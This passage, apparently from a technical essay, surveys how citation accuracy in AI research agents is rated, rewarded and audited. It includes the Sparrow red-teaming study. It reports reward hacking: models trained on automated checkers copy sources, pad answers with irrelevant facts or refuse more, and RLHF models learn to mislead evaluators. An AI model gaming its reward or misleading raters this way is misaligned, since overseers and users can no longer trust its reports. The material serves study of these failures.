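The other experiments come closer to rating. Si and colleagues asked people to decide whether claims were true. The participants weren't selected for skill, but they spent time reading the passages. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators practised first, had their error rates checked, and on the passage questions earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. Instructions and pay can make people look at the evidence, but they don't give people time to read a long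 passage or show them what a quotation leaves out.

The judges' skill also matters. In the debate experiment, each judge in the better half got at least 90% of human debates right, compared with 84% for the whole group. A developer could find skilled judges by testing candidates on questions with known answers. DeepMind selected GopherCite's raters by testing how well they agreed with its researchers, rather than how well they spotted false answers.

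## Automated checks in place of human raters

Choosing better raters and giving them more time would help, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open deep research agent for 4,000 steps, and at each step the agent wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions. That makes about a million long answers to score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a person to fact-check one long answer. At that price, having people score every answer in the *DR Tulu* training run would have cost about $4 million.

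Errors in long answers are also easy to miss. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. A rater who had already checked forty citations could easily overlook the discrepancy. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which compared human and machine checking, found that people made mistakes because they didn't read passages carefully.

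### Checking a two-sentence answer

Suppose an agent writes: "The Pellow Point light first shone in 1871. Its tower is 31 metres tall, and it has had no keeper since 1988." The first sentence cites the tourist website. The second cites a register of historic buildings and a newspaper profile of the last keeper. A typical automated check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, so "its tower" becomes "the Pellow Point lighthouse's tower".
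2. Software fetches the text of each cited page.
3. A checker, which is usually another language model, compares each claim with the pages cited for it and decides whether they support it.
4. Software counts the results.

| Claim | What the cited pages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The light first shone in 1871 | The tourist website gives 1871 | Supported |
| The tower is 31 metres tall | The register gives 31 metres | Supported |
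| The lighthouse has had no keeper since 1988 | The profile gives no date for the keeper's departure | Not supported |

Citation recall is 2/3, because the pages support two of the three claims. Citation precision is also 2/3, because the profile supports none of them. Under Liu and colleagues' sentence-level rules, the whole second sentence counts as unsupported, so recall falls to 1/2 and precision to 1/3 for the same answer and sources.

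Sentence-level scoring can also penalise a good citation. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, one that supports all of it and another that supports only one of its claims. The sentence-level method marked the second citation as redundant, although it was reasonable to include.

### From a definition to checkers that search

These checks are based on the standard "attributable to identified sources", which *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defines first for self-contained statements and then for sentences that depend on context. Sparrow's reply about the speed of light in water, for example, can't be checked without the user's earlier question.

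In 2023, Gao and colleagues automated the measurement of citation recall and precision with a benchmark called ALCE. Their checker was an entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Many developers have since replaced entailment models with general language models given written instructions, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes.

Other checkers ignore the answer's own citations. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into short facts and compares them with a chosen body of knowledge, such as Wikipedia:

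score = facts the source supports / all facts in the answer

This measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. SAFE, a checker from 2024, searches the web for evidence instead. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE extracts claims, replaces vague references, and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. The developers of a later checker, VeriScore, argued that this last step also discarded many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, but it gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question.

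ALCE tests whether an answer is supported by the sources it cites. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore come closer to testing whether the answer is true, because they check it against evidence the agent didn't choose.

### How often checkers agree with people

ALCE's entailment model agreed with human labels on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. It couldn't detect partial support, and Gao and colleagues' annotators accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant.

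Partial support still causes most disagreements. In the TREC comparison, which covered 45 systems and 36 topics, GPT-4o gave the same label as a person 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% when people started from a model's label and corrected it. Some of that rise may come from people deferring to the label, as Si and colleagues' participants deferred to ChatGPT's explanations. But human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since another person who judged disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge.

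Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *FACTUM* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 between a Llama model and human assessors, and 0.71 between the assessors. The sample contained only 100 judgements, so the model may have been slightly better or worse than a person.

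Leung and colleagues, at the accounting firm PwC, set a harder test. They generated a long report on 25 topics, inserted errors into about 60% of its claims, and asked eight language models to judge 624 pairs of claims and citations. The sources supported only 18.4% of the claims. The judges' kappas for whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and no judge was reliably better than the others. GPT-5-mini scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly a twentieth of the cost. These scores may overstate the judges' performance, since six language models, including two of the judges, drafted the reference labels before a person reviewed them.

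Similar scores can hide opposite mistakes. Leung and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.67, but their kappas differ. The scores, the kappas and the 18.4% figure are enough to calculate roughly how many claims each judge accepted.

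| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| Supported claims accepted, of 115 | about 94 | about 63 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, of 509 | about 70 | about 10 |

So GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 14% of unsupported claims, and Gemini about 2%. The difference matters in training, where an agent gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of unsupported claims, and its mistakes are independent, then

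chance that at least one of eight unsupported claims passes = 1 − (1 − *f*)⁸

That is about 70% for GPT-5.4-mini and 15% for Gemini. The stricter judge also rejects nearly half of the supported claims, which would discourage the agent from making them.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that polling several judges doesn't cancel out such biases, because an average of differently biased judges still doesn't show where the correct threshold lies. Its remedy is to measure the judges against a set of human labels, so automation still needs some human checking.

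### Rewarding true claims

By 2024, developers were training models on automated checks as well as testing them. *FactAlign* (2024), for instance, used a SAFE-style checker. Chen and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with VeriScore as part of the reward. Their model answered without searching or citing sources. If an answer contains *T* claims and the web supports *F* of them,

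reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
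| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least popular answers, because the model had learned to add true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Replacing the detail term with the preference term fixed much of this problem but lowered precision by about six points. VeriScore also produced the final precision scores, though in a different implementation, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because of the expense.

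Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others, including FactAlign. When they trained all five on the same Llama model, none was significantly better overall than the original model. In their version of Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of biographies contained irrelevant claims that the reward still counted as correct, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 18 points. But they used only a tenth of the original training, so this doesn't show that the full method fails. Their criticism of the scoring is stronger because it doesn't depend on the amount of training. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

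### Rewarding supported claims

For agents that answer from retrieved passages, the easiest way to score well is to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages support. If an agent copies a share ρ of its sentences, then

reward = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*_c − *s*ₐ)

where *s*ₐ and *s*_c are the shares of its own and its copied sentences that the checker accepts. In one collection of answers with human labels, 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. With those figures, a model could raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% by copying everything, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences.

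The researchers then trained a model called Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ambiguous factual questions.

| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Answer length | Questions refused | Expected short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
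| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three trained versions scored higher for support but included fewer of the expected answers. The penalties stopped the increase in copying, but the model then refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released."

Pham and colleagues' method gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote most of it, the passages support it, and the checker couldn't have confirmed it from the question alone. It scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from a good one beside it. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%. People confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. But the share of expected short answers stayed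 within a point of the original models', so by that measure the answers were no more often correct. Another drawback is that the trained models refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer.

DR Tulu's reward combined citation checks with question-specific criteria that a language model wrote and revised during training. Compared with the version trained only on examples, reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0 on a set of scientific questions. Accuracy on three sets of short factual questions rose by much less, from 58.0% to 61.3% on average. On SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts, it barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.9%. (The short-question results appear to come from a version only a quarter of the way through training, so the comparison is rough.)

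The citation reward may not have caused all of this. When Shao and colleagues continued a training run with and without it, overall performance was similar. They switched the reward off after 650 steps because the checks made training much slower, then restored it for the last 650 after citation quality had dropped. *MCite-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that search visual documents, reports that citation precision rose slightly without a citation reward but soon levelled off. Together, these results suggest that rewarding good answers improves citations a little, but that sustaining the improvement requires a citation reward.

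Such rewards can be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* bases 60% of its citation reward on citation quality and 40% on formatting, so a well-formatted answer with no useful citations could earn 0.4 out of 1. Its checker may also label a statement "fully supported" when the source supports only "most information" in it, so an otherwise accurate sentence with a wrong date could receive that label.

### Faithful quotations from false sources

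An automated checker can read a whole 5,000-token passage, which people in the RLHF experiments had no time to do, and Chen and colleagues cut the time to verify an answer to under five seconds. But automated checkers also make mistakes, which models learn to exploit during training. These checkers accept copied sentences and irrelevant facts, whereas human evaluators accepted invented statistics.

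A checker that judges only the supplied text can't detect a false source any better than a rater can, so the Pellow Point answer still passes on 1871. Some checkers can accept a claim without the text. An evaluation prompt published with DR Tulu, for example, tells the model to do so if only the source's title is available and that title suggests the paper is relevant.

A checker that runs its own search might find the harbour log, which gives the date as 1874, and also several sites that copied 1871 from the tourist page. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that FActScore avoids this problem by assuming its sources don't conflict. Sources on the open web do conflict, so the verdict depends on which pages the search returns. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, or the language model acting as judge, altered scores more than any of the training methods did.

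Detecting such errors requires reference answers that the checker didn't produce. Shao and colleagues had such answers for 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, because medical experts had already agreed on the key facts. They scored each report on four criteria, including whether it contained those facts and what share of its cited claims the sources supported. DR Tulu was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini on the share of supported claims, but its reports contained fewer of the experts' facts.

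## Audits and user votes on deployed systems that cite

The developers of WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow tested their own research models, whereas auditors test finished products made by others. They type in questions as any user would, save the answers and compare them with the pages they cite.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used citation recall and precision to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 questions to each system, including real Google searches, recent posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 raters had all passed a practice test. They rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked its citations, which took about four minutes per answer.

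| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 | Wording shared with the source, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 | 31.3 |

On average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. YouChat's citations supported one sentence in nine, yet raters found its answers the most useful. They rated usefulness before checking anything, so the ratings reflect how the answers look to someone who hasn't opened a source.

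Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. But the four rows of the table reproduce this figure, so it appears to rest on only four data points. If precision and usefulness were unrelated, four points would still produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The usefulness scores also differ by less than 0.3 points.

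The proposed explanation is that the systems copy sentences from the pages they cite. A page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Pham and colleagues later found the same weakness when they rewarded a model for supported sentences.

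Average recall also depended on the type of question. It was 63.4% for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which few web pages answer directly. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true.

### Checking medical citations

Medical researchers have divided citation errors more finely. In *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on questions about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers checked whether each cited source was real and whether it contained the information. They allowed for four outcomes, including one in which the link leads to the wrong page but that page contains the information.

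*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also considers whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on the study's design, its age, the patients it covered and who published it. A chatbot could accurately quote a real trial in young men to an elderly woman, for whom the result might not hold. The article also describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. A working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even for models that retrieved documents before answering.

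Invented references are a separate problem, and their frequency depends on whether the model can search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers models that had to name papers on intensive neurological care from memory, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of an agent with a search engine.

### News answers in 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They used 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers.

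The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited page didn't support, answers without sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, so an assistant's sourcing record in this test did not indicate how often it got the facts wrong.

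Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or nobody could check, such as crediting the Canadian broadcaster CBC while linking only to other sites. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction to use a broadcaster's material may have caused this. People who ask without that instruction may see the fault less often.

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced convincing links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham refuse collectors contained two quotations that appear to be made up and one that was reworded. Of all the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. GopherCite's restriction to exact passages would have prevented invented and reworded quotations.

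More often the source was real but did not support the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they create an impression of research. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Yle that he was the pope and cited Wikipedia's page about Yle.

Other false answers were supported by the sources they cited. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Perplexity listed the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla as a reason people dislike the cars, but its source was a joke in a satirical column. GopherCite had made the same kind of mistake with *Fahrenheit 451*.

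The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and the report compares the 362 answers from that test with 237 from 2025. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop of about 3.4 standard errors if we treat the answers as independent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, or 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The first test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so a like-for-like comparison might have shown more improvement.

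The journalists may have judged strictly, because their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences and belong to the EBU, which wants regulators to act. When it announced the study, the EBU (2025) called for continuous monitoring because the products change so fast. But it was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

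### Google's summaries in 2026

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers the same product that Li and Aral used in their trust experiment. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of all the searches, but for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions. According to WashU (2026), the university's own account, the researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the cited pages. About 11% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by those pages. In most of these cases, the pages didn't contain the claim.

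This looks much better than the 31% of answers with sourcing problems in the EBU and BBC study, but that figure counts answers and this one counts claims. The university's figures imply about 13 claims per summary. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, then

share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

The real share is probably lower, because a summary with one bad claim is likely to have others. Still, an 11% error rate per claim could leave most summaries with at least one claim their sources don't support.

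The sites Google cited had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary results for the same searches. But source quality was only weakly related to whether the summary matched the sources, so citing better sites would probably not fix the 11%.

The AI company Oumi, working for *The New York Times*, tested whether Google's AI Overviews were accurate and whether the linked pages supported them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA benchmark in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these rates divides the answers into three groups: correct and fully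 supported, correct but not fully supported, and incorrect.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers became more accurate, but fewer were both correct and supported by the linked pages. This is probably because a stronger model can answer more questions from its training, and Google then shows pages that are merely about the same subject. Raters who accepted only supported answers would now reject more than half of the correct ones. GopherCite had the opposite problem on TruthfulQA, where many of its answers were supported but false.

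Oumi's 56% and Washington University's 11% are results for the same product only weeks apart. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and its developers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, whereas plenty of recent pages cover trending topics. Oumi also judged whole answers and reported support only for the correct ones.

Google called Oumi's analysis flawed because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also checked the results with its own AI model, which can make mistakes.

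Two of the wrong answers show different weaknesses. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. A rater who saw the passage could have caught this. Google also said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another, as the sources did in the Pellow Point example.

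Oumi's analysis also produced an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, which The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* repeats. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this assumes that every search produces a summary. If only 13.7% do, then

571 million × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

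Even this may be too high, since it applies the error rate from SimpleQA's difficult questions to ordinary searches.

There is less outside evidence about deep research agents. At Google's rate of 11%, a report with 100 claims would contain about 11 that its sources don't support, but the agents' actual rate could be quite different. They can correct themselves, but they also combine many sources, which creates more chances to misstate one. Shao and colleagues' comparison of reports on gene variants wasn't independent, because they had built one of the systems they compared.

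### What users vote for

Auditors read the cited pages, while ordinary users judge an answer by what they see. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) could measure that difference in *Search Arena* because they collected votes from people using search-based models and then checked a sample of the citations.

One website let visitors ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025 it collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Visitors asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of the questions. In most, they asked for things such as analysis, recommendations or a synthesis of several sources.

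The researchers related the votes to features of the answers with an extended version of the formula behind WebGPT's reward model:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

*s* is the overall strength of the model that wrote the answer, *d* is the difference between the two answers on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. The last column of the table below gives the chance that A wins if the models are equally strong and A leads by one unit on that feature alone. The units are normalised, so one unit is not one citation.

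| Feature | β | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | Not significant | – |
| Citing community sites such as Substack | 0.061 | 52% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones were. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. Similarly, Li and Aral's participants barely reacted to a bad link.

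The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, because the votes show only a correlation and nobody varied the citations while keeping the answers the same. The researchers counted supported and unsupported claims in each answer, and a detailed answer tends to have more of both, so users may simply have liked the detail. The figures for support also come from only about 800 conversations labelled by a language model, which marked some citations as irrelevant even though they were close to the subject. Wikipedia's score may be negative because its articles are long and often out of date for questions about recent events.

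Users sometimes preferred answers with fewer sources. Models that reason at length before answering cited fewer pages than similar models that don't, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant ones, but they generally won more often.

A separate comparison shows that search can help even when users can't see citations. Researchers put the same Gemini model on a general chat website, with and without search, and hid the citations. Users had no clear preference overall, choosing the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. On factual questions, however, they significantly preferred the version with search, whose answers tended to contain more precise dates, names and figures.

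### Why votes could reward the look of evidence

A developer could train a reward model on votes like these. If supporting and irrelevant citations predict wins equally well, the reward model would score them nearly equally, and reinforcement learning would then favour whichever was easier to produce. A page on the same subject as a claim is nearly always available, but finding one that supports the claim can take several searches, and sometimes none exists. The agent would therefore learn to add citations without checking whether they support its claims.

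Votes might also fail to penalize answers that are contradicted by their own sources. In the Search Arena data, such answers were not significantly less likely to win, although the sample may have contained too few of them to detect an effect. Votes can even reward false answers. In the RLHF experiments described earlier, a model trained on votes from a public chatbot website became much better at persuading people to accept its wrong answers.

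Visitors to Search Arena only had to say which answer they preferred, whereas the raters who trained GopherCite and Sparrow had to judge the evidence. Three experts who voted on 100 of the same Search Arena comparisons agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, excluding ties. Sparrow's raters agreed with each other about as often when choosing among three answers, so the two sets of votes probably differ mainly in what people were asked to judge.

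Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with separate measures of factual accuracy and how well the citations support the claims. An agent trained on this combination would gain less from citing irrelevant pages, as long as the automated checker could recognise them. The researchers did not train such an agent.

### How often people open the sources

People rarely click on the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. They saw an AI summary on 12,593 of 68,879 different searches, and clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

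The real figure for summaries may be somewhat above 1%, because Pew repeated the searches in April to find out what people had seen, and some summaries could have changed by then. Pew also recorded at most three links per summary, though most summaries had three or more. Even if it missed half of the clicks, people opened a source on only about one visit in fifty.

Surveys give higher click-through figures, partly because they count people instead of visits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, which could include people who open only one link a month.

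The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines (cited in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news, and only about 10% of people use them for news each week. If all of the 4% were weekly users, about 40% of weekly users would click through regularly, so the survey doesn't show that nearly all chatbot users ignore the sources.

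Pew's records are better evidence of what happens after a typical answer, at least on Google in 2025. Most people searching for a quick fact will not discover that a link is irrelevant, so an agent can give poor citations for a long time without its users noticing.

### What an outsider can't see

An audit doesn't reveal how a company trained its product, including whether the raters who helped train it saw its sources. If Gemini cites badly, the cause could be its training data, its reward model, the search system or the software that adds links to a finished answer. Google changed the model behind its summaries between Oumi's two tests, but it may have changed other parts as well, so we can't attribute the drop in supported answers to the model alone.

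The results also go out of date quickly. The EBU and BBC tested versions based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Washington University's researchers finished collecting data in April 2026 for a paper to be presented in October. Even a test repeated on the same day may give a different result, because Google can answer identical searches differently within seconds.

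## Probing Sparrow for rule violations

Auditors of deployed products asked the sort of questions that ordinary users ask, but Glaese and colleagues also tested how Sparrow behaves when someone is trying to make it misbehave. They paid people to have hostile conversations with it and trained it on the results. Testers could still make the finished agent break a rule in 8% of such conversations.

### The rules

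Sparrow has 23 rules. Some require it to be helpful by answering the question, staying on topic and not repeating itself, for example. Others cover false statements that raters might let pass, such as a claim to have a body or to have done something in the physical world. The rest forbid harmful language or posing as a person. The table gives four of the rules in shortened form, each with an invented attack.

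| Category | Rule | An attack a tester might try |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Make no harmful generalisations about groups of people | Ask which nationality has the worst drivers |
| Hate and harassment | Make no threatening statements | Ask for a message that will scare a neighbour into repaying a debt |
| Presenting itself as human | Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs | Ask which football team it supports |
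| Misinformation | Do not offer financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine | Mention £5,000 in savings and ask which shares to buy |

The researchers wrote rules against likely harms identified in published research, then looked for conversations in which the model broke them. They could not rely on the model's past failures to write the rules, because prompted Chinchilla rarely used harmful language unless a user pushed it to. A legal expert at the company advised on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. Each rule had to be short and make sense alone, because a tester would see only one at a time.

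DeepMind called these rules preliminary and did not try to make the list complete. It said that a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and the people affected by the agent's behaviour.

### The test

In each conversation, testers tried to make the agent break one of the first 18 rules only, and marked on a scale whether it had followed that rule. Glaese and colleagues dropped the "unsure" marks and sorted the rest into "broke" and "followed". The testers took turns with the different versions of the agent.

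Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. DeepMind reports that the original dialogue model, from which Sparrow was developed, did so roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 20% for the original model. By either figure, Sparrow's violation rate was at least 60% lower.

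Two published replies show Sparrow following its rules. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow said it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, and offered to talk about something else. When another user asked if it would like to go into space, Sparrow answered that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere. Neither user tried very hard to make Sparrow break a rule, and a persistent tester would have rephrased the question.

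### How the attacks became training data

The probing conversations served three purposes in training. The main one was to train the rule reward model, another copy of Chinchilla with further training. Its input includes both the conversation and the wording of a rule, so one model can handle all 23 rules. Because each judgement applies to a particular rule, the researchers can change how much each rule counts, or which takes priority when two conflict, without paying for new ratings.

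The researchers also used failed attacks to train Sparrow. In the supervised stage, where the model learns by imitation, they included its replies from probing conversations in which it had kept the rule and the rater had judged the conversation at least good. These replies were examples of how to decline a request without ruining the conversation.

Finally, Sparrow practised on the conversations during reinforcement learning. The software cut them off at random points and had Sparrow write the next reply, so Sparrow practised responding to testers' half-finished attacks. The software mixed these conversations with friendly ones, questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", and hostile questions generated by prompting Chinchilla. Sparrow also practised by playing both the user and the agent. If a reply was valid and scored well enough, the software added it to the conversation and saved the longer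 version as a new starting point, up to a limit of 12 statements.

Each of the agent's replies earned a reward with three parts:

reward = preference score + average rule score + adjustments for valid form and brevity

Sparrow lost no reward for breaking rules while playing the user, which makes sense because a hostile user has to be allowed to say hostile things.

The preference and rule models produce numbers on different scales, so before adding them the software rescaled each one by its recent average and standard deviation. This step probably matters a good deal. With 23 rules, a reply whose chance of keeping one rule falls from 0.98 to 0.40 loses only

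(0.98 − 0.40) / 23 ≈ 0.025

from its average rule score. But suppose that the average usually varies by only 0.02 from reply to reply. After rescaling, the loss would then be about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to cancel a large advantage in preference. So during reinforcement learning a single likely violation can still count heavily, as long as most replies keep most rules.

### When a popular answer outweighs a rule

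The reranking formula described earlier multiplies a preference term, which is 0.5 for an answer of average appeal, by the geometric mean of the 23 rule probabilities, without any such rescaling.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user says their blood pressure tablets make them dizzy and asks whether to stop taking them. One candidate reply confidently tells them to halve the dose. Raters would like it, so its preference term is 0.73, but the rule model estimates only a 0.4 chance that it follows the rule against medical advice. A duller candidate suggests calling the doctor who prescribed the tablets. Its preference term is 0.5, and it has a 0.98 chance of following every rule.

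| Candidate | Preference term | Rule term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the dose | 0.73 | (0.4 × 0.98²²)^(1/23) ≈ 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Call the doctor | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Sparrow tells the user to halve the dose, even though the rule model puts the chance of a violation at 60%. Because the score is averaged over 23 rules, one likely violation barely lowers it. The duller answer would be chosen only if the estimated chance that the dosing advice keeps the medical rule fell below about 0.02%, and few classifiers are ever that certain.

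Other formulas would have chosen the doctor. Multiplying the 23 probabilities together would give the confident answer 0.19 and the duller one 0.31. Using only the lowest probability would give them 0.29 and 0.49. But in a plain product, small errors accumulate. An answer with 0.96 on every rule would have a rule term of 0.39, against 0.63 for an answer with 0.98 on every rule, although the two are about equally safe. If only the lowest probability counts, one false alarm is enough to discard a good answer.

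Averaging also penalizes a single violation less as the list of rules grows. With 1,000 rules, an answer that had a 1% chance of following one rule and was certain to follow the rest would keep 99.5% of its score. Glaese and colleagues found that their rule model worked well with the number of rules they had, but expected to need a different design for hundreds or thousands. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* that a larger set would probably have to be somewhat hierarchical, with a lot of detail beneath high-level rules.

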